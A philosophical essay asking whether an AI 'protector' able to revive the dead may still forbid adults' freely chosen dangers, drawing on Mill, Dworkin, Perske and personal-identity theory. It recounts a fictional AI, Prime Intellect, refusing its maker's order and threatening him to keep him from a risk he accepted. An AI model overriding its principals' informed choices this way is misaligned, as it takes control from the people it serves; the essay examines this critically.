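# Mind Backups, Guaranteed Revival and the Conflict Between Safety and Liberty

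## The conflict between protection and liberty, and what revival would change

Guaranteed revival is the assumption that no death has to be final, because someone will always repair the dead person's body and brain or recreate the person from a stored copy of the mind. Nobody can promise that today. The assumption affects an old question in ethics and politics about how far one party may go to keep an adult out of danger when the adult would rather face it. A very powerful AI would make this question more pressing, because it might be able to prevent almost any accident and might also carry out the revivals.

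Suppose a healthy woman of forty, in her right mind, wants to make a kind of parachute jump that kills one jumper in a thousand (an invented figure). She knows the odds. An AI watches over her and everyone around her, and it could stop her by grounding the plane or locking the hangar. Such an AI is a "protector", meaning an AI that is able and willing to keep people from harm and whose permission or inaction decides which dangers they can face. It can't make the jump safer without turning it into a different one that she doesn't want.

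If the protector lets her and others like her jump, about one in every thousand will die, and it could have prevented each of those deaths. Someone who makes a hundred such jumps has a roughly 9.5 per cent chance of being killed. Standing back may also be wrong. Even the philosopher John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of individual liberty, counted saving a fellow creature's life among the duties that society may enforce.

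If the protector stops her, it must also stop the other 999, since it can't tell in advance which jumper will die. If it could, it would only need to warn that one about her parachute, and she would probably welcome the warning. All of them lose the jump and, though this is harder to quantify, their standing as adults who decide such things for themselves. A protector that applied its rule evenly would also have to consider restricting other risky activities, such as those involving mountains, motorcycles and open water.

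AI companies already write guidance on a mild version of this choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, allows the model to voice concern about a legal but very dangerous activity, then asks it to respect that the decision is the person's. It also lists a harm's reversibility among the factors that affect how much weight the harm gets. The choice is much harder when an AI can physically prevent the activity than when it can only advise or decline to help. For this harder case, *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may, for the sake of a person's longer-term good, constrain or resist what she says she wants, and who has the standing to define that good.

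### The dignity of risk

People who care for the disabled had this argument decades ago. Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, argued against too much safety. (The title uses what was then the standard term for people with intellectual disabilities.) Perske had worked in pastoral counselling before running an association for disabled children in Omaha, Nebraska. He drew on normalization, the programme of giving disabled people lives as close as possible to everyone else's, and took it further than many of his peers. He thought integration applied to danger as well as to housing, work and recreation.

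Perske was troubled by how thoroughly the staff of institutions had removed risk from residents' lives. They limited where residents went, what jobs they did, how they spent their free time and whom they could be close to. Men and women lived apart, sometimes for life. Architects routinely designed "super-safe" buildings. Perske tells of a ten-year-old named Billy who wandered away from one institution and got lost in the woods in freezing weather. The institution called in its off-duty staff to search. Two disabled teenagers, Ray and Elmer, asked to join in and had to wait while a staff member sought permission from superiors. Ray and Elmer found him. Another 75 teenagers with similar disabilities lived there, and Perske thought they might have joined the search faster than the staff did if they had been allowed their share of risk before.

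A study tour of Sweden and Denmark showed him the alternative. In Stockholm he found social clubs of about twenty members that mixed college students with disabled young people. Disabled members had to learn to get from home to the downtown clubroom alone before gaining full membership, and the organisers sometimes left a group in an unfamiliar part of the city to find its own way back. At a workshop in Örebro, fifteen deaf young men and adolescents ran heavy lathes. Because they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break and fly in their faces, their foreman taught them to watch for it. Some residences had spiral staircases where a person walking down the wrong side could fall and be killed.

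Some of Perske's reasons for admiring all this are practical. People grow by taking risks, and sooner or later they will face a danger that a sheltered life has not prepared them for. His other reasons concern standing. When others shield someone from everything, he learns what they think of him, and the rest of the world comes to think it too. Perske asked why we so seldom suppose that a disabled man or woman can be courageous, and he concludes that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". The practical reasons would weaken in a world where a protector always prevented harm, but the reasons about standing might survive there, and they are the ones that bear on revival.

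The essay is limited as evidence. Perske reported what he saw on a tour and gave no count of injuries, and his suggestion that the foremen's high expectations helped keep the workers safe is, as he more or less says, conjecture. He also asked for less than his title might suggest. He wanted a "fair and prudent share" of risk, matched to what each person could manage. He judged this by what other people did, so a disabled worker who could use the ordinary punch press safely should be given it. If a protector kept everybody from parachuting, the parachutist could not complain of unequal treatment. She would have to argue that adults in general have a claim to some danger, which is a broader claim than Perske made.

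His idea has nevertheless spread. In *40 Big Ideas*, the University of Minnesota's Institute on Community Integration sees it as the foundation of the self-determination movement and of person-centred planning, in which disabled people shape their own support. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) applies it to generative AI for older people with cognitive impairment, where a safety feature can help users but also limit their choices.

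### Paternalism and self-regarding danger

The staff in those institutions meant well, and philosophers call well-meant interference paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for it: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because it believes this will make her better off or keep her from becoming worse off. Grounding the parachutist for her own safety meets all three conditions. Grounding her because she might land on a playground fails the third, since the reason is other people's safety.

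Paternalists disagree about how far they may go. Soft paternalists would hold the parachutist back only long enough to find out whether she knows the odds and is choosing voluntarily. Mill's example was a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. Soft paternalists would stop him to tell him about the bridge, then let him cross if he still wanted to. Hard paternalists think it can be right to stop him even after he knows. Paternalists also disagree about what sort of mistake justifies stepping in. Dworkin imagines a man who tries to jump from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, and another who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A weak paternalist, who corrects errors of fact but not of value, restrains only the man who expects to float. A strong paternalist may restrain both. The parachutist has her facts right and wants to jump despite the risk, so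 only a paternalist who is both hard and strong would keep her on the ground.

Mill rejected paternalism of that kind for adults. He held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is never a sufficient reason, though anyone may argue or plead with her. She is sovereign over whatever affects only herself, and over whatever affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. A self-regarding danger is therefore one that threatens only the person who chooses it. Mill knew that what happens to one person usually affects others through her, so he counted only effects that are direct and come "in the first instance". By this definition, the parachutist's jump can be self-regarding even if she has a daughter who would grieve and a crew may have to look for her body, so long as the pilot has agreed to fly and nobody lives under the drop zone.

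Mill excluded children from his doctrine. Dworkin reads him as placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interfere with adults of sound mind. The exceptions that Mill and Dworkin allowed largely involve choices that can't be reversed, such as Mill's example of selling oneself into slavery. Choosing to die seems the clearest case of an irreversible choice, but revival would make it reversible.

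### Rescue, restoration and reconstruction

"Revival" can mean three different things, which preserve different amounts of a person. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov catalogue the proposals, from freezing to time travel, and say that none is possible yet. They note that doctors keep moving the line between living and dead as their methods improve, so they use a firmer line called information-theoretic death, the point at which nobody could ever recover the information that made up the personality from the remains of the brain.

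Rescue means saving or repairing the same body and brain, at or after the moment of death, without using a copy. Restarting a stopped heart is a familiar example. Cryonics is a more ambitious one, in which technicians cool a dead body to about −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and store it in the hope that future medicine can repair it. The repair might be done by tiny robots that work through the brain cell by cell. Rescue preserves the original brain, along with any memories and traits that survived the damage. A protector with good enough medicine might rescue the parachutist if her heart stops on landing, but not if the fall destroys her brain.

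Restoration means making a living person from a backup after the original has died. A backup is a stored record of someone's mind, complete enough to make a working mind from it later. Restoration can succeed even when the brain is gone. It preserves memory, character and skill as they were at the time of the recording, but not the brain that held them, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for the result to be the same person. It requires a way to record a mind faithfully, storage that survives whatever kills the original, and a new body or computer to run the record on. Turchin and Chernyakov concede that nobody yet knows how to make such a recording. They mention the idea of microscopic machines in the brain that would read or gradually replace its neurons, outlive the body, and transmit the last state of the mind as it dies. Cryonics also becomes restoration if technicians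 only scan the frozen brain and build a mind from the scan, because the result is a copy and the original brain has served as a storage medium.

In reconstruction, no copy of the mind exists, so an AI has to infer it from indirect traces such as letters, messages, recordings, DNA and other people's recollections. People who want this for themselves could record their lives around the clock and add tests and self-descriptions, which Turchin and Chernyakov expect to run to tens of terabytes. Early attempts have used far less. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes an effort to model a man who died suddenly in September 2022. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text, and draws on 2,000 pages of his private messages and 1,300 pages of scientific publications. A model built on such traces may sound like him to his friends but still lack most of what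 he remembered and never mentioned. Because reconstruction involves too much guesswork to support a guarantee, guaranteed revival means that rescue or restoration will always follow a death.

### The lost interval

Restoration loses the memories and skills gained since the last backup, which rescue mostly preserves. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a conscious robot called Shriya who pays for a backup once a year and dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, made from the last backup. To her it feels as though she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has to retake her knitting course and doesn't remember anything she promised anyone in July.

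Those five months are a lost interval, the stretch of life between the last backup and the death, which the restored person does not remember. Schwitzgebel's example concerns an AI person, but the definition also fits a human being with a backup. If backups were yearly and death were equally likely on any day, the interval would average six months. A backup on the morning of the jump would cut it to hours. Schwitzgebel also considers longer intervals. Shriya might be unable to afford a backup for ten years, and so come back at twenty-five after dying at thirty-five. Or her only record might date from when she was five, in which case the restoration looks much more like a death.

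### The question that revival raises

If death could always be undone, would a protector have any reason left to forbid a danger that someone freely chooses? She chooses freely if she would pass the soft paternalist's check, which requires that she know the odds and act voluntarily. Forbidding goes beyond warning her or pleading with her, both of which even Mill allowed. She endangers only herself, so the protector can't appeal to the safety of bystanders. Without revival, it can still point to the one chance in a thousand that she will be gone for good. Guaranteed revival seems to remove that reason, but stopping her would restrict her liberty as much as before.

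Some would answer that the protector should now let her jump, and let everyone else take whatever risks they like if they endanger only themselves. Others reply that the woman who wakes up after a restoration is somebody new, and that the jumper is as dead as she would have been without a backup. One could also accept that she comes back and still count her death as a harm, perhaps one that varies with how much she had changed since the backup, a possibility Schwitzgebel raises in *New in Draft*. Risk-takers may object that a danger that can't do them lasting harm is not the danger they wanted. Whoever keeps the backups also decides who returns and when, which may be more power than anyone should hold over people they claim to have set free. The dispute also depends on how certain revival and survival would have to be before a protector could rely on them, and on whether people who know that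 their injuries and deaths are reversible would take many more risks than they do now.

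## The case that guaranteed revival lets a protector permit any danger

The case for letting the parachutist jump concerns a danger that someone has freely chosen and that threatens only that person. It can be set out in a few steps.

1. A protector's reason to forbid such a danger is that the chooser may suffer a serious and irreversible loss.
2. Guaranteed revival removes that loss.
3. No other reason to forbid the danger outweighs the chooser's liberty.
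4. The protector should therefore permit the danger.

Mill doesn't need this argument, because he would have let her jump without a backup. It is meant for the hard paternalist and for a protector that can't stand by while people die. With a backup, either could let her jump and still care about her life as much as before.

The conclusion holds however great the danger. Let p be the chance that an activity kills her and r the chance that revival then fails. The chance that she is gone for good is p × r. Without revival, r is 1, and for her parachute jump the product is one in a thousand. If revival never fails, r is 0, so the product is 0 for any value of p. The argument then applies equally to jumping without a parachute, and to any number of jumps.

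To cover injuries, the argument must also assume that a protector able to rebuild a dead body can mend a living one. A guarantee of revival alone would not help a jumper who survives with a broken spine, and she might be better off dying on landing and being revived.

People who reject the conclusion disagree about where the argument goes wrong. If a restored copy is a new person, premise 2 is false for restoration, although it may still hold for rescue. People who think death does harm even when it is reversed can also reject premise 2, because the lost interval never comes back. Or they can reject premise 3, because they think even a temporary death is bad enough to justify stopping the risk-taker. Risk-takers who want real danger could accept every step of the argument and still be dissatisfied.

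Premise 2 assumes that someone can guarantee revival without taking away more liberty than the permission gives back. The worry about whoever keeps the backups applies to this assumption, and doubts about the reliability of revival also bear on premise 2. Premise 3 would be harder to defend if people took many more risks once they could recover from anything, because the harms of each temporary death would add up.

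### Why irreversible choices are a special case

Some people who otherwise dislike paternalism support Premise 1. In *On Liberty*, Mill allowed anyone to seize a man about to cross a damaged bridge if there was no time to warn him. He thought this hardly infringed the man's liberty, since liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man has no desire to fall into the river. But where the harm is possible and not certain, Mill thought only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think. By this standard, others should only warn the parachutist.

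Mill's example seems to depend on irreversibility, though he doesn't mention it in this passage. If a bystander seizes the man by mistake, he loses a minute and can still cross, but he drowns if the bystander mistakenly hangs back. It makes sense to grab him first and explain afterwards because a needless delay is so much easier to put right than a death. This difference would shrink if someone could always revive him.

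Mill was much more explicit about permanence when he wrote about slavery. He approved of the rule that a contract to sell oneself as a slave is void. His usual reason for leaving people alone was that a voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable, or at least endurable. A servant who can leave at any time is not a slave, however hard the work, but a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. From then on, his remaining a slave is no evidence that he wants to be one. Mill thought the point applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any engagement, except a contract about money, should leave people without "liberty of retractation", meaning freedom to back out.

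Death also ends all later use of a person's liberty, yet Mill lets the man on the bridge risk it. The difference may be that the man only risks losing his liberty, whereas the person who sells himself into slavery is certain to lose it. If so, Mill's view of slavery gives a protector little justification for stopping the parachutist from jumping. It still shows that a firm opponent of paternalism could think irreversible choices need separate treatment.

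Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* draws on another passage of Mill's, from the *Principles of Political Economy*. Mill said there that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but he made an exception for someone who tries "to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him in the distant future. We trust people's judgement because it rests on experience, so a choice that someone makes before having the experience, and can't take back afterwards, doesn't deserve the same trust.

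Revival would weaken that exception, though how much depends on the kind of revival. After a rescue, the parachutist might remember the fall and decide never to jump again. If the protector restored her from a backup made that morning, she would not remember the jump. She would have to rely on other people's accounts of it, and might jump again.

Dworkin then developed his own theory of when interference is acceptable, based on what restrictions fully rational people would agree to in advance, knowing how ignorant and weak-willed they can be. Odysseus, for instance, ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Dworkin suggested that rational people would take out "a kind of insurance policy" against decisions that are "far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible". He insisted that each feature matters. Someone who loves games may find it hard to give up chess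 after taking it up, but the decision won't ruin his life.

Dworkin wondered whether heroin would seriously interfere with an addict's normal plans if a cheap and adequate supply were readily available. He was conceding that a change in circumstances can remove the reason to interfere with a choice, even if the choice itself stays the same. Guaranteed revival would be such a change. The parachute jump would still be dangerous but no longer irreversible, so Dworkin's insurance policy would no longer clearly cover it.

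He rejected an absolute ban on suicide and supported an enforced waiting period, even though he called suicide all too irrevocable and thought that people usually decide on it when they aren't thinking clearly. He also imagined a board that would have to talk with the person but whose approval would not be required. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held a similar view. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) reports that Feinberg thought the state could prevent self-regarding harmful conduct only if it was substantially nonvoluntary, or if a temporary intervention was necessary to find out whether it was. A short delay is easier to defend when the loss it might prevent is permanent.

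These writers can make such exceptions without abandoning their respect for liberty. Someone who wants people to run their own lives will want them to be able to notice a mistake and change course. An irreversible choice can take that ability away. A protector who blocks such a choice can claim to be defending the chooser's future liberty, without needing a theory of what is good for her. Dworkin drew nearly this principle from Mill's remarks on slavery, holding that interference is justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person herself. If her revival is guaranteed, the protector can hardly use that defence to keep her from risking death.

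Dworkin also recognised grounds for paternalism other than irreversibility. He worried about people who decide under extreme pressure, and about smokers who know the statistics but discount an illness that lies decades away. The argument excludes these cases by assuming that the chooser knows the odds and acts voluntarily, but a protector would have to check whether both are true.

Dworkin's seat-belt example is harder to avoid. He described a driver who knows the risks but insists that the bother of fastening the belt outweighs them. Dworkin was inclined to call this irrational, and predicted that after a bad crash the driver would admit that the inconvenience hadn't been so terrible. I think that prediction would be much less likely to hold if revival and repair were guaranteed.

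 The driver might lose an afternoon to the repairs and still dislike the belt.

### Whether any other reason outweighs liberty

Premise 3 is a claim that something doesn't exist, so nobody can prove it outright, but ordinary practice gives it some support. Adults run marathons, fast for days and drink themselves into hangovers. All of this hurts, but few people would use force to stop it, partly because these adults recover. If a temporary death is a much worse harm of the same kind, a protector should treat it the same way, though whether it is the same kind of harm is open to dispute.

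Dworkin ended his essay with a rule that strengthens the case. If society can achieve its purpose without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. Suppose the protector's purpose is to keep the parachutist alive over the long run. Revival achieves this without restricting her liberty, so the protector must choose it over a ban, even if rebuilding her is expensive. On this view, a protector that could revive people would owe them revival before it could forbid them anything. The rule gives a different result if the purpose is to spare her the experience of being killed, because revival doesn't prevent that experience.

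Dworkin also cared about how much a restriction takes away. Requiring seat belts barely changes driving, but banning mountain-climbing takes away something that may be central to a climber's idea of who he is. He thought people are entitled to take some risks with their lives, even very great ones. The parachutist is in the climber's position. Dworkin also put the burden of proof on the authorities, adapting a maxim from criminal law to say that it is better for two men to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly.

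Still, at least one of his reasons for a ban would apply even if revival were guaranteed. He thought the law should forbid duelling because otherwise many men would have to prove their courage in ways they would rather not. Reviving the loser wouldn't relieve that pressure and might increase it, since a man who declined a challenge could no longer say he had a family to think of. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that duelling isn't self-regarding. But people do many dangerous things in groups, and a climber or parachutist may also go along because her friends would think less of her if she stayed behind.

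### A fictional protector before and after revival

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel written in 1994, Roger Williams imagines the same protector with and without the power to revive people. The protector, an AI called Prime Intellect, follows the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless doing so conflicts with the First.

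Early in the story, Prime Intellect can talk and appear on a screen but cannot control the physical world. Its maker, a programmer called Lawrence, takes it to television studios, and at one a man stands up with a rifle and shoots the monitor. Lawrence escapes and, though afraid, believes in his work enough to be willing to go back on stage. Prime Intellect objects but can't lock him in, so it threatens to stay off the screen if he goes. When Lawrence says he will order it to appear, it tells him it cannot obey.

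This is hard paternalism, because Lawrence knows the danger and accepts it. But the refusal depends on the risk. Williams has Lawrence tell two military men that Prime Intellect would undoubtedly change its mind if he could convince it that he was safe from snipers. At the same meeting, Lawrence concludes that the military staged the attack as a test and that the gunman never meant to kill him. If he is right, Prime Intellect restricted him because of a danger that didn't exist. A protector that can't undo a death has to act on its estimate of the risk, and people lose liberty whenever that estimate is too high.

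Soon afterwards Prime Intellect learns to move matter at a distance. In a nearby hospital, a nurse gives too much morphine to Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old cancer patient, and her heart stops. Prime Intellect rescues her by squeezing the heart until it can restore a rhythm, then removing the morphine from her body molecule by molecule.

Almost six centuries later, Caroline is 690 but has the body of a young woman. She lives with trillions of others in a world that Prime Intellect runs. She is the champion of the Death Jockeys, who compete to die in inventive ways and always come back to life. She knows that Prime Intellect dislikes the sport, so far as a computer can dislike anything, but it permits it under an agreement called a Death Contract.

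In the contract that the novel describes most fully, a young man named Timothy challenges Caroline to enter a deadly scenario he has designed. She sets a limit of twelve hours. Prime Intellect acknowledges this and breaks off contact. Anyone can normally summon it with a word, but Caroline can't during the contract. Timothy can call the contract off because the scenario takes place in his part of the world. Otherwise, it runs until the twelve hours are up or Caroline is about to die, when the First Law brings Prime Intellect back. She dies well within the limit and at once finds herself whole again, with a little fading pain and no gap in her memory.

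Caroline can't end the contract herself, so for up to twelve hours she gives up the freedom to back out that Mill wanted in nearly every engagement. The time limit makes this easier to accept than slavery. In *On Liberty*, Mill cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's conviction that engagements involving personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited period. The limit also matters because revival doesn't help a person who is badly hurt but not dying. Without it, she could remain in pain, unable to call for help, for as long as her host let it go on.

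Lawrence and Caroline were both willing, and the First Law is the same in both cases. Prime Intellect refused to let Lawrence take what was probably a small risk of death, but it lets Caroline die on purpose now that it can bring her back. The First Law has no exception for consent, so Prime Intellect must also have decided that it may allow harm that is voluntary and temporary. In effect, it has accepted premise 3 as well as premise 2.

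Prime Intellect extends this thinking to people who committed murder before it took over. Despite a huge demand to punish or eliminate them, it refused, saying that they could no longer hurt anyone and that there was no point. This goes well beyond a case for permitting dangers that people choose for themselves. Prime Intellect treats prevention as the only purpose of punishment. Anyone who believes that murderers deserve to suffer for what they did would say that punishing them still has a point, especially as their victims never came back. Caroline suspects that Prime Intellect really refused because of a mistake in Lawrence's programming.

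She also dislikes what has become of death. Timothy is twenty-two and has been through his own scenario twenty-three times. When he defends it as "just a game", she answers, "That is exactly the problem." She remembers years in a nursing home, in pain from cancer, with no idea that she would be restored to health. To her, death means suffering without expecting rescue, and Timothy's version leaves that out. (Iain M. Banks's Culture novels take up a similar complaint.) She still makes contracts, though, so she isn't asking for a ban.

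Prime Intellect has forbidden one kind of death since Caroline infected herself with rabies, which attacks the nervous system. It took fifty-six hours to realise that it couldn't repair the damage, backtrack, and put her together again. She did not exist during that time, which makes her the only person in that world who has ever been dead.

She had been as willing as she was under any contract, and she did come back, but the revival was slow and failed at the first attempt. Prime Intellect probably permits a danger only when it is confident that it can revive the person, so her wish to take the risk is not enough. Williams doesn't state its motive, however, and it may simply have objected to her being dead for two days. That would count against premise 3, because Prime Intellect would then have forbidden the danger over a loss from which she fully recovered.

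The novel illustrates the argument without recommending it. In his later commentary *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams calls his AI under-engineered and says it has no implicit ethical system. He thinks even an entity on that scale would make mistakes unless its understanding and control were both perfect. Since the damage from a mistake grows with the power behind it, he thinks such a machine would need rules for managing risk. The ban on rabies experiments, adopted after the first failure, looks like such a rule.

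The rabies case also differs from the contracts in how Caroline returned. When she dies under a contract, Prime Intellect steps in at the last moment and she carries on from where she was. After the rabies, it could not save her nervous system and seems to have rebuilt her from an earlier state, which is closer to restoration than to rescue. Everyone in the novel, including Caroline, takes the woman who came back to be the woman who died, and Premise 2 is true only if they are right.

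## The objection that a restored copy is not the person who died

Suppose the parachutist records a backup on the morning of her jump, and the clinic restores it by mistake at noon, while she is falling with a failed parachute. The protector tells her over the radio not to worry, since she is already awake in the clinic. This wouldn't reassure her, because she is still about to hit the ground, even though someone with her memories will go on living.

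If the clinic had followed its plan, it would have waited until the parachutist was dead, then used the same record and method to produce a woman with the same memories. Only the order of events would have been different. If the woman in the clinic was somebody else while the parachutist was falling, it is hard to see how the parachutist's death a minute later could turn her into the parachutist. Proudfoot and Copeland (2012), in *AI's New Promise*, raise the same puzzle about a customer who has signed up for a computer copy of his mind that will start running when he dies. The company's server starts the copy early, and the customer complains and demands that the company delete it.

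The objection is that a restored copy is a new person, so restoration does not remove the loss, contrary to premise 2. It applies even if the copy is conscious and has a body of flesh and blood. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences as Chalmers, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Philosophers call the twins qualitatively identical, because they are exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. The dispute about restoration is over numerical identity.

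Most of the literature is about uploading, or copying a mind into a computer. Uploading is destructive if the scan destroys the brain. The parachutist's backup came from a nondestructive scan, which the brain survives.

### The branching argument

Chalmers sets out the reasoning behind the clinic's mistake without endorsing it. A copy that exists alongside the original is not the original, so a copy is not the original when the first brain is gone either. In another version of the argument, the clinic waits until the parachutist is dead and then restores her backup twice, so that two women, A and B, wake up in separate rooms.

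1. A and B come from the same record by the same method, so if either of them is the parachutist, both are.
2. Identity is transitive, which means that if A is the parachutist and the parachutist is B, then A is B.
3. But A and B are two people. One can be asleep while the other is awake.
4. So neither of them is the parachutist.
5. Making B did nothing to A, so A would not have been the parachutist even if the clinic had stopped at one.

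This is a case of branching, in which two or more people are psychologically continuous with one earlier person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, character and intention. According to the most popular theories, this continuity makes someone the same person from one year to the next. The argument is awkward for those theories because A and B are both continuous with the woman who made the recording.

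They usually reject step 5 by adding a condition. A later person is you if she is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is at the same time. By this rule the parachutist survives one restoration but not two. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, calls the condition arbitrary. It doesn't explain how the second copying could destroy someone whom the first had saved, except that a contradiction would otherwise follow.

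The condition also has odd results. When the clinic restored the backup at noon, two people became continuous with the woman who had made the recording. Under the condition, she therefore stopped existing in mid-air, and a new woman with false memories carried on falling. Olson imagines Martians secretly scanning his brain and running the result, which would end his life in mid-sentence without anyone, including him, noticing. A protector that relied on the condition would have to prevent anyone from ever running a second copy. Proudfoot and Copeland consider whether future AIs might enforce this, but point out that a company could fairly object that a fire or an earthquake might destroy a single copy.

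Closest-continuer theories handle the clinic's mistake better. They hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. That being is the woman in the air while the parachutist is falling, and the woman in the clinic once the fall kills her. A defender of guaranteed revival needs this result because it explains why the order of events matters.

On this theory, the woman in the clinic becomes the parachutist because of something that happens to somebody else several miles away. A woman can become a widow in this way, since her husband's death makes her one wherever she is. But whether the woman in the clinic is the person who boarded the plane this morning doesn't seem to depend on what happens to somebody else, and Chalmers expects some people to find the theory unacceptable for this reason.

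### Organisms, faxes and programs

Olson thinks that branching is only a symptom of a deeper problem. He argues that people are material things, and that no one can move a material thing, such as a stone or a dog, just by sending information about it. He also holds that no material thing can survive losing all its matter at once, although our bodies replace nearly all their atoms gradually over the years.

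Olson thinks we appear to be organisms, though he allows that we might be brains. A scan may leave an organism unharmed, injure it or destroy it, but it never moves the organism into the computer. If he is right, the parachutist is a particular living animal, and once the fall destroys that animal, nothing the clinic does with its records can bring her back. Building the copy from flesh would make no difference, because it would be different flesh.

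*Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Jonah Goldwater, 2021) illustrates the problem with a fax machine that belonged to Goldwater's father. As a child, Goldwater couldn't understand how a piece of paper could go down a telephone line, or why it was still there afterwards. He eventually realised that the paper hadn't gone anywhere, and that one machine had sent the other instructions for printing a second sheet.

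Goldwater then compares a novelist with a painter. If every early copy of a novel burns but later ones survive, the novelist still has her novel, whereas a painter whose canvas burns has lost the painting, however good the reproductions are. Goldwater explains that a novel is an abstract object, which can exist in many copies at once, while a painting is one particular thing. He concludes that uploading could preserve people only if they were like novels. Nearly all theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, treat people as particular things. Memory-based theories may seem to support uploading, Goldwater says, because "transferring" a memory is ambiguous. It can mean moving the brain that holds the memory, as in posting a letter, or copying what the memory contains, as in faxing one.

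If people were like novels, branching would do no harm, because A and B would both be the parachutist, just as two paperbacks can both be *Moby-Dick*. But a novel also exists while its only copy sits unread on a shelf, so the parachutist would survive the fall as long as her record was safe, and the protector would never need to restore her. Defenders of this view would presumably reply that a person exists only while something is running the record, but that would make a person unlike a novel in an important way.

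In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Pete Mandik takes the comparison between minds and novels seriously, but Susan Schneider objects that abstract things have no location, never change and cause nothing, whereas minds change and make things happen. At best, she argues, a mind is one running instance of a program, and that instance is physical. Olson makes a similar complaint. Goldwater replies to Olson that authors can revise a novel itself, as well as particular copies of it, though Goldwater takes no position on whether minds are abstract.

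Their chapter also describes someone much like the parachutist. She uses rented android bodies, and because she keeps backups and expects to live forever, she takes up skydiving and climbs Everest. They contrast her hope with the case of Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has his mind copied to escape a brain tumour but wakes up on the operating table, still in his old body. Objects normally follow a continuous path through space, and Jake's brain hasn't moved. The parachutist would have much the same experience when she got up from the scanner on the morning of her jump. Still, Jake's waking up on the table is weak evidence that the copy isn't him, since the copy would remember lying down with a tumour and waking without one.

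### If identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of this debate, accepted that branching is a problem for identity but denied that this makes branching as bad as death. In the example that Proudfoot and Copeland retell, Parfit is one of three identical triplets, and his two brothers have suffered fatal brain injuries. Surgeons divide Parfit's brain and put one half into each brother's body. Parfit suggested that there might be no true answer to whether he would be either of the resulting people. But he would stand in the same relation to each of them, which he called relation R, and he thought this relation is what matters in survival.

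Parfit's reasoning uses the same principle as step 5 of the branching argument. If only one transplant had worked, he would have had everything he could reasonably want from survival, and the success of the other operation can't take that away. So he would lose nothing important by having two successors, even if neither was strictly him. In the same way, the parachutist could agree that her copy is numerically a different person and still look forward to the copy's life much as she looks forward to her own old age. Premise 2 would then be close enough to true.

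This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the logic of identity is the whole issue. But it requires people to change what they care about, and Olson doubts that they could. He imagines that kidnappers will scan his brain without harming it, run the result on a computer, and then torture either the man with his body or the computer person. They let him choose which. If relation R were all that mattered, he should be indifferent. He says he would far rather they tortured the computer person, even if he were completely selfish.

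In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Kenneth Hayworth (2010), who advocates preserving brains for later uploading, uses a very similar case to argue the opposite. A researcher tells a man called John that he will make a perfect copy of him and then stick a pin into one of the two men. John understands the copying machine and says it makes no difference which one. After the copying, neither man can tell who is the original, so they call themselves John A and John B. When the researcher announces that he will stick the pin in John A, John A is afraid and John B is relieved. Hayworth concludes that John's first answer was right and that natural selection has made our feelings about the self illogical.

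Neither case settles the matter, since John is invented and Olson reports only what he would choose. Olson admits that he isn't very confident and may be wrong about his own interests. But John A's fear seems reasonable to me, as he is the one who will feel the pin. Hayworth says that nothing physical ties John A more closely to his own future than to John B's, because everyone's atoms change. Olson's distinction between gradual and sudden replacement is an answer to this, because John A will keep most of his matter for the next ten minutes and shares none of it with John B.

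Hayworth also has an argument that doesn't depend on John. He distinguishes the momentary self, which is whatever someone is aware of right now, from the stored self, which consists of a person's memories, skills and habits. He argues that the momentary self contains very little and can't tell when most of the person has gone, although we tend to think it is unique and must continue without a break. Brain damage took away Clive Wearing's memories of his past and his ability to form new ones. When he stops to think, he believes he has just become conscious for the first time, but while he is playing the piano he seems not to notice that anything is missing. Hayworth concludes that the stored self is the one worth saving, and that uploading would save it.

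The example shows that a feeling of continuity is poor evidence of survival. It is less clear whether memories are what we should want to save. In the forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, Usul takes almost the opposite view, that he would still be himself if he lost every memory and died senile in a hospital bed. Hayworth also has to accept that one person can exist as several copies, and he says there is no real answer to when they become separate individuals. He calls how much weight to give each kind of self a personal preference, which makes uploading a cure for death only for people who share his preference.

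Michael Cerullo goes further than Parfit and tries to show that identity itself survives copying. Under his theory, psychological branching identity, a person's consciousness continues wherever her psychological structure does, even in two places at once. Carboncopies has published a defence of this idea for nondestructive uploading, against the common assumption that the original stream of consciousness stays in the old brain while an unrelated one begins in the copy.

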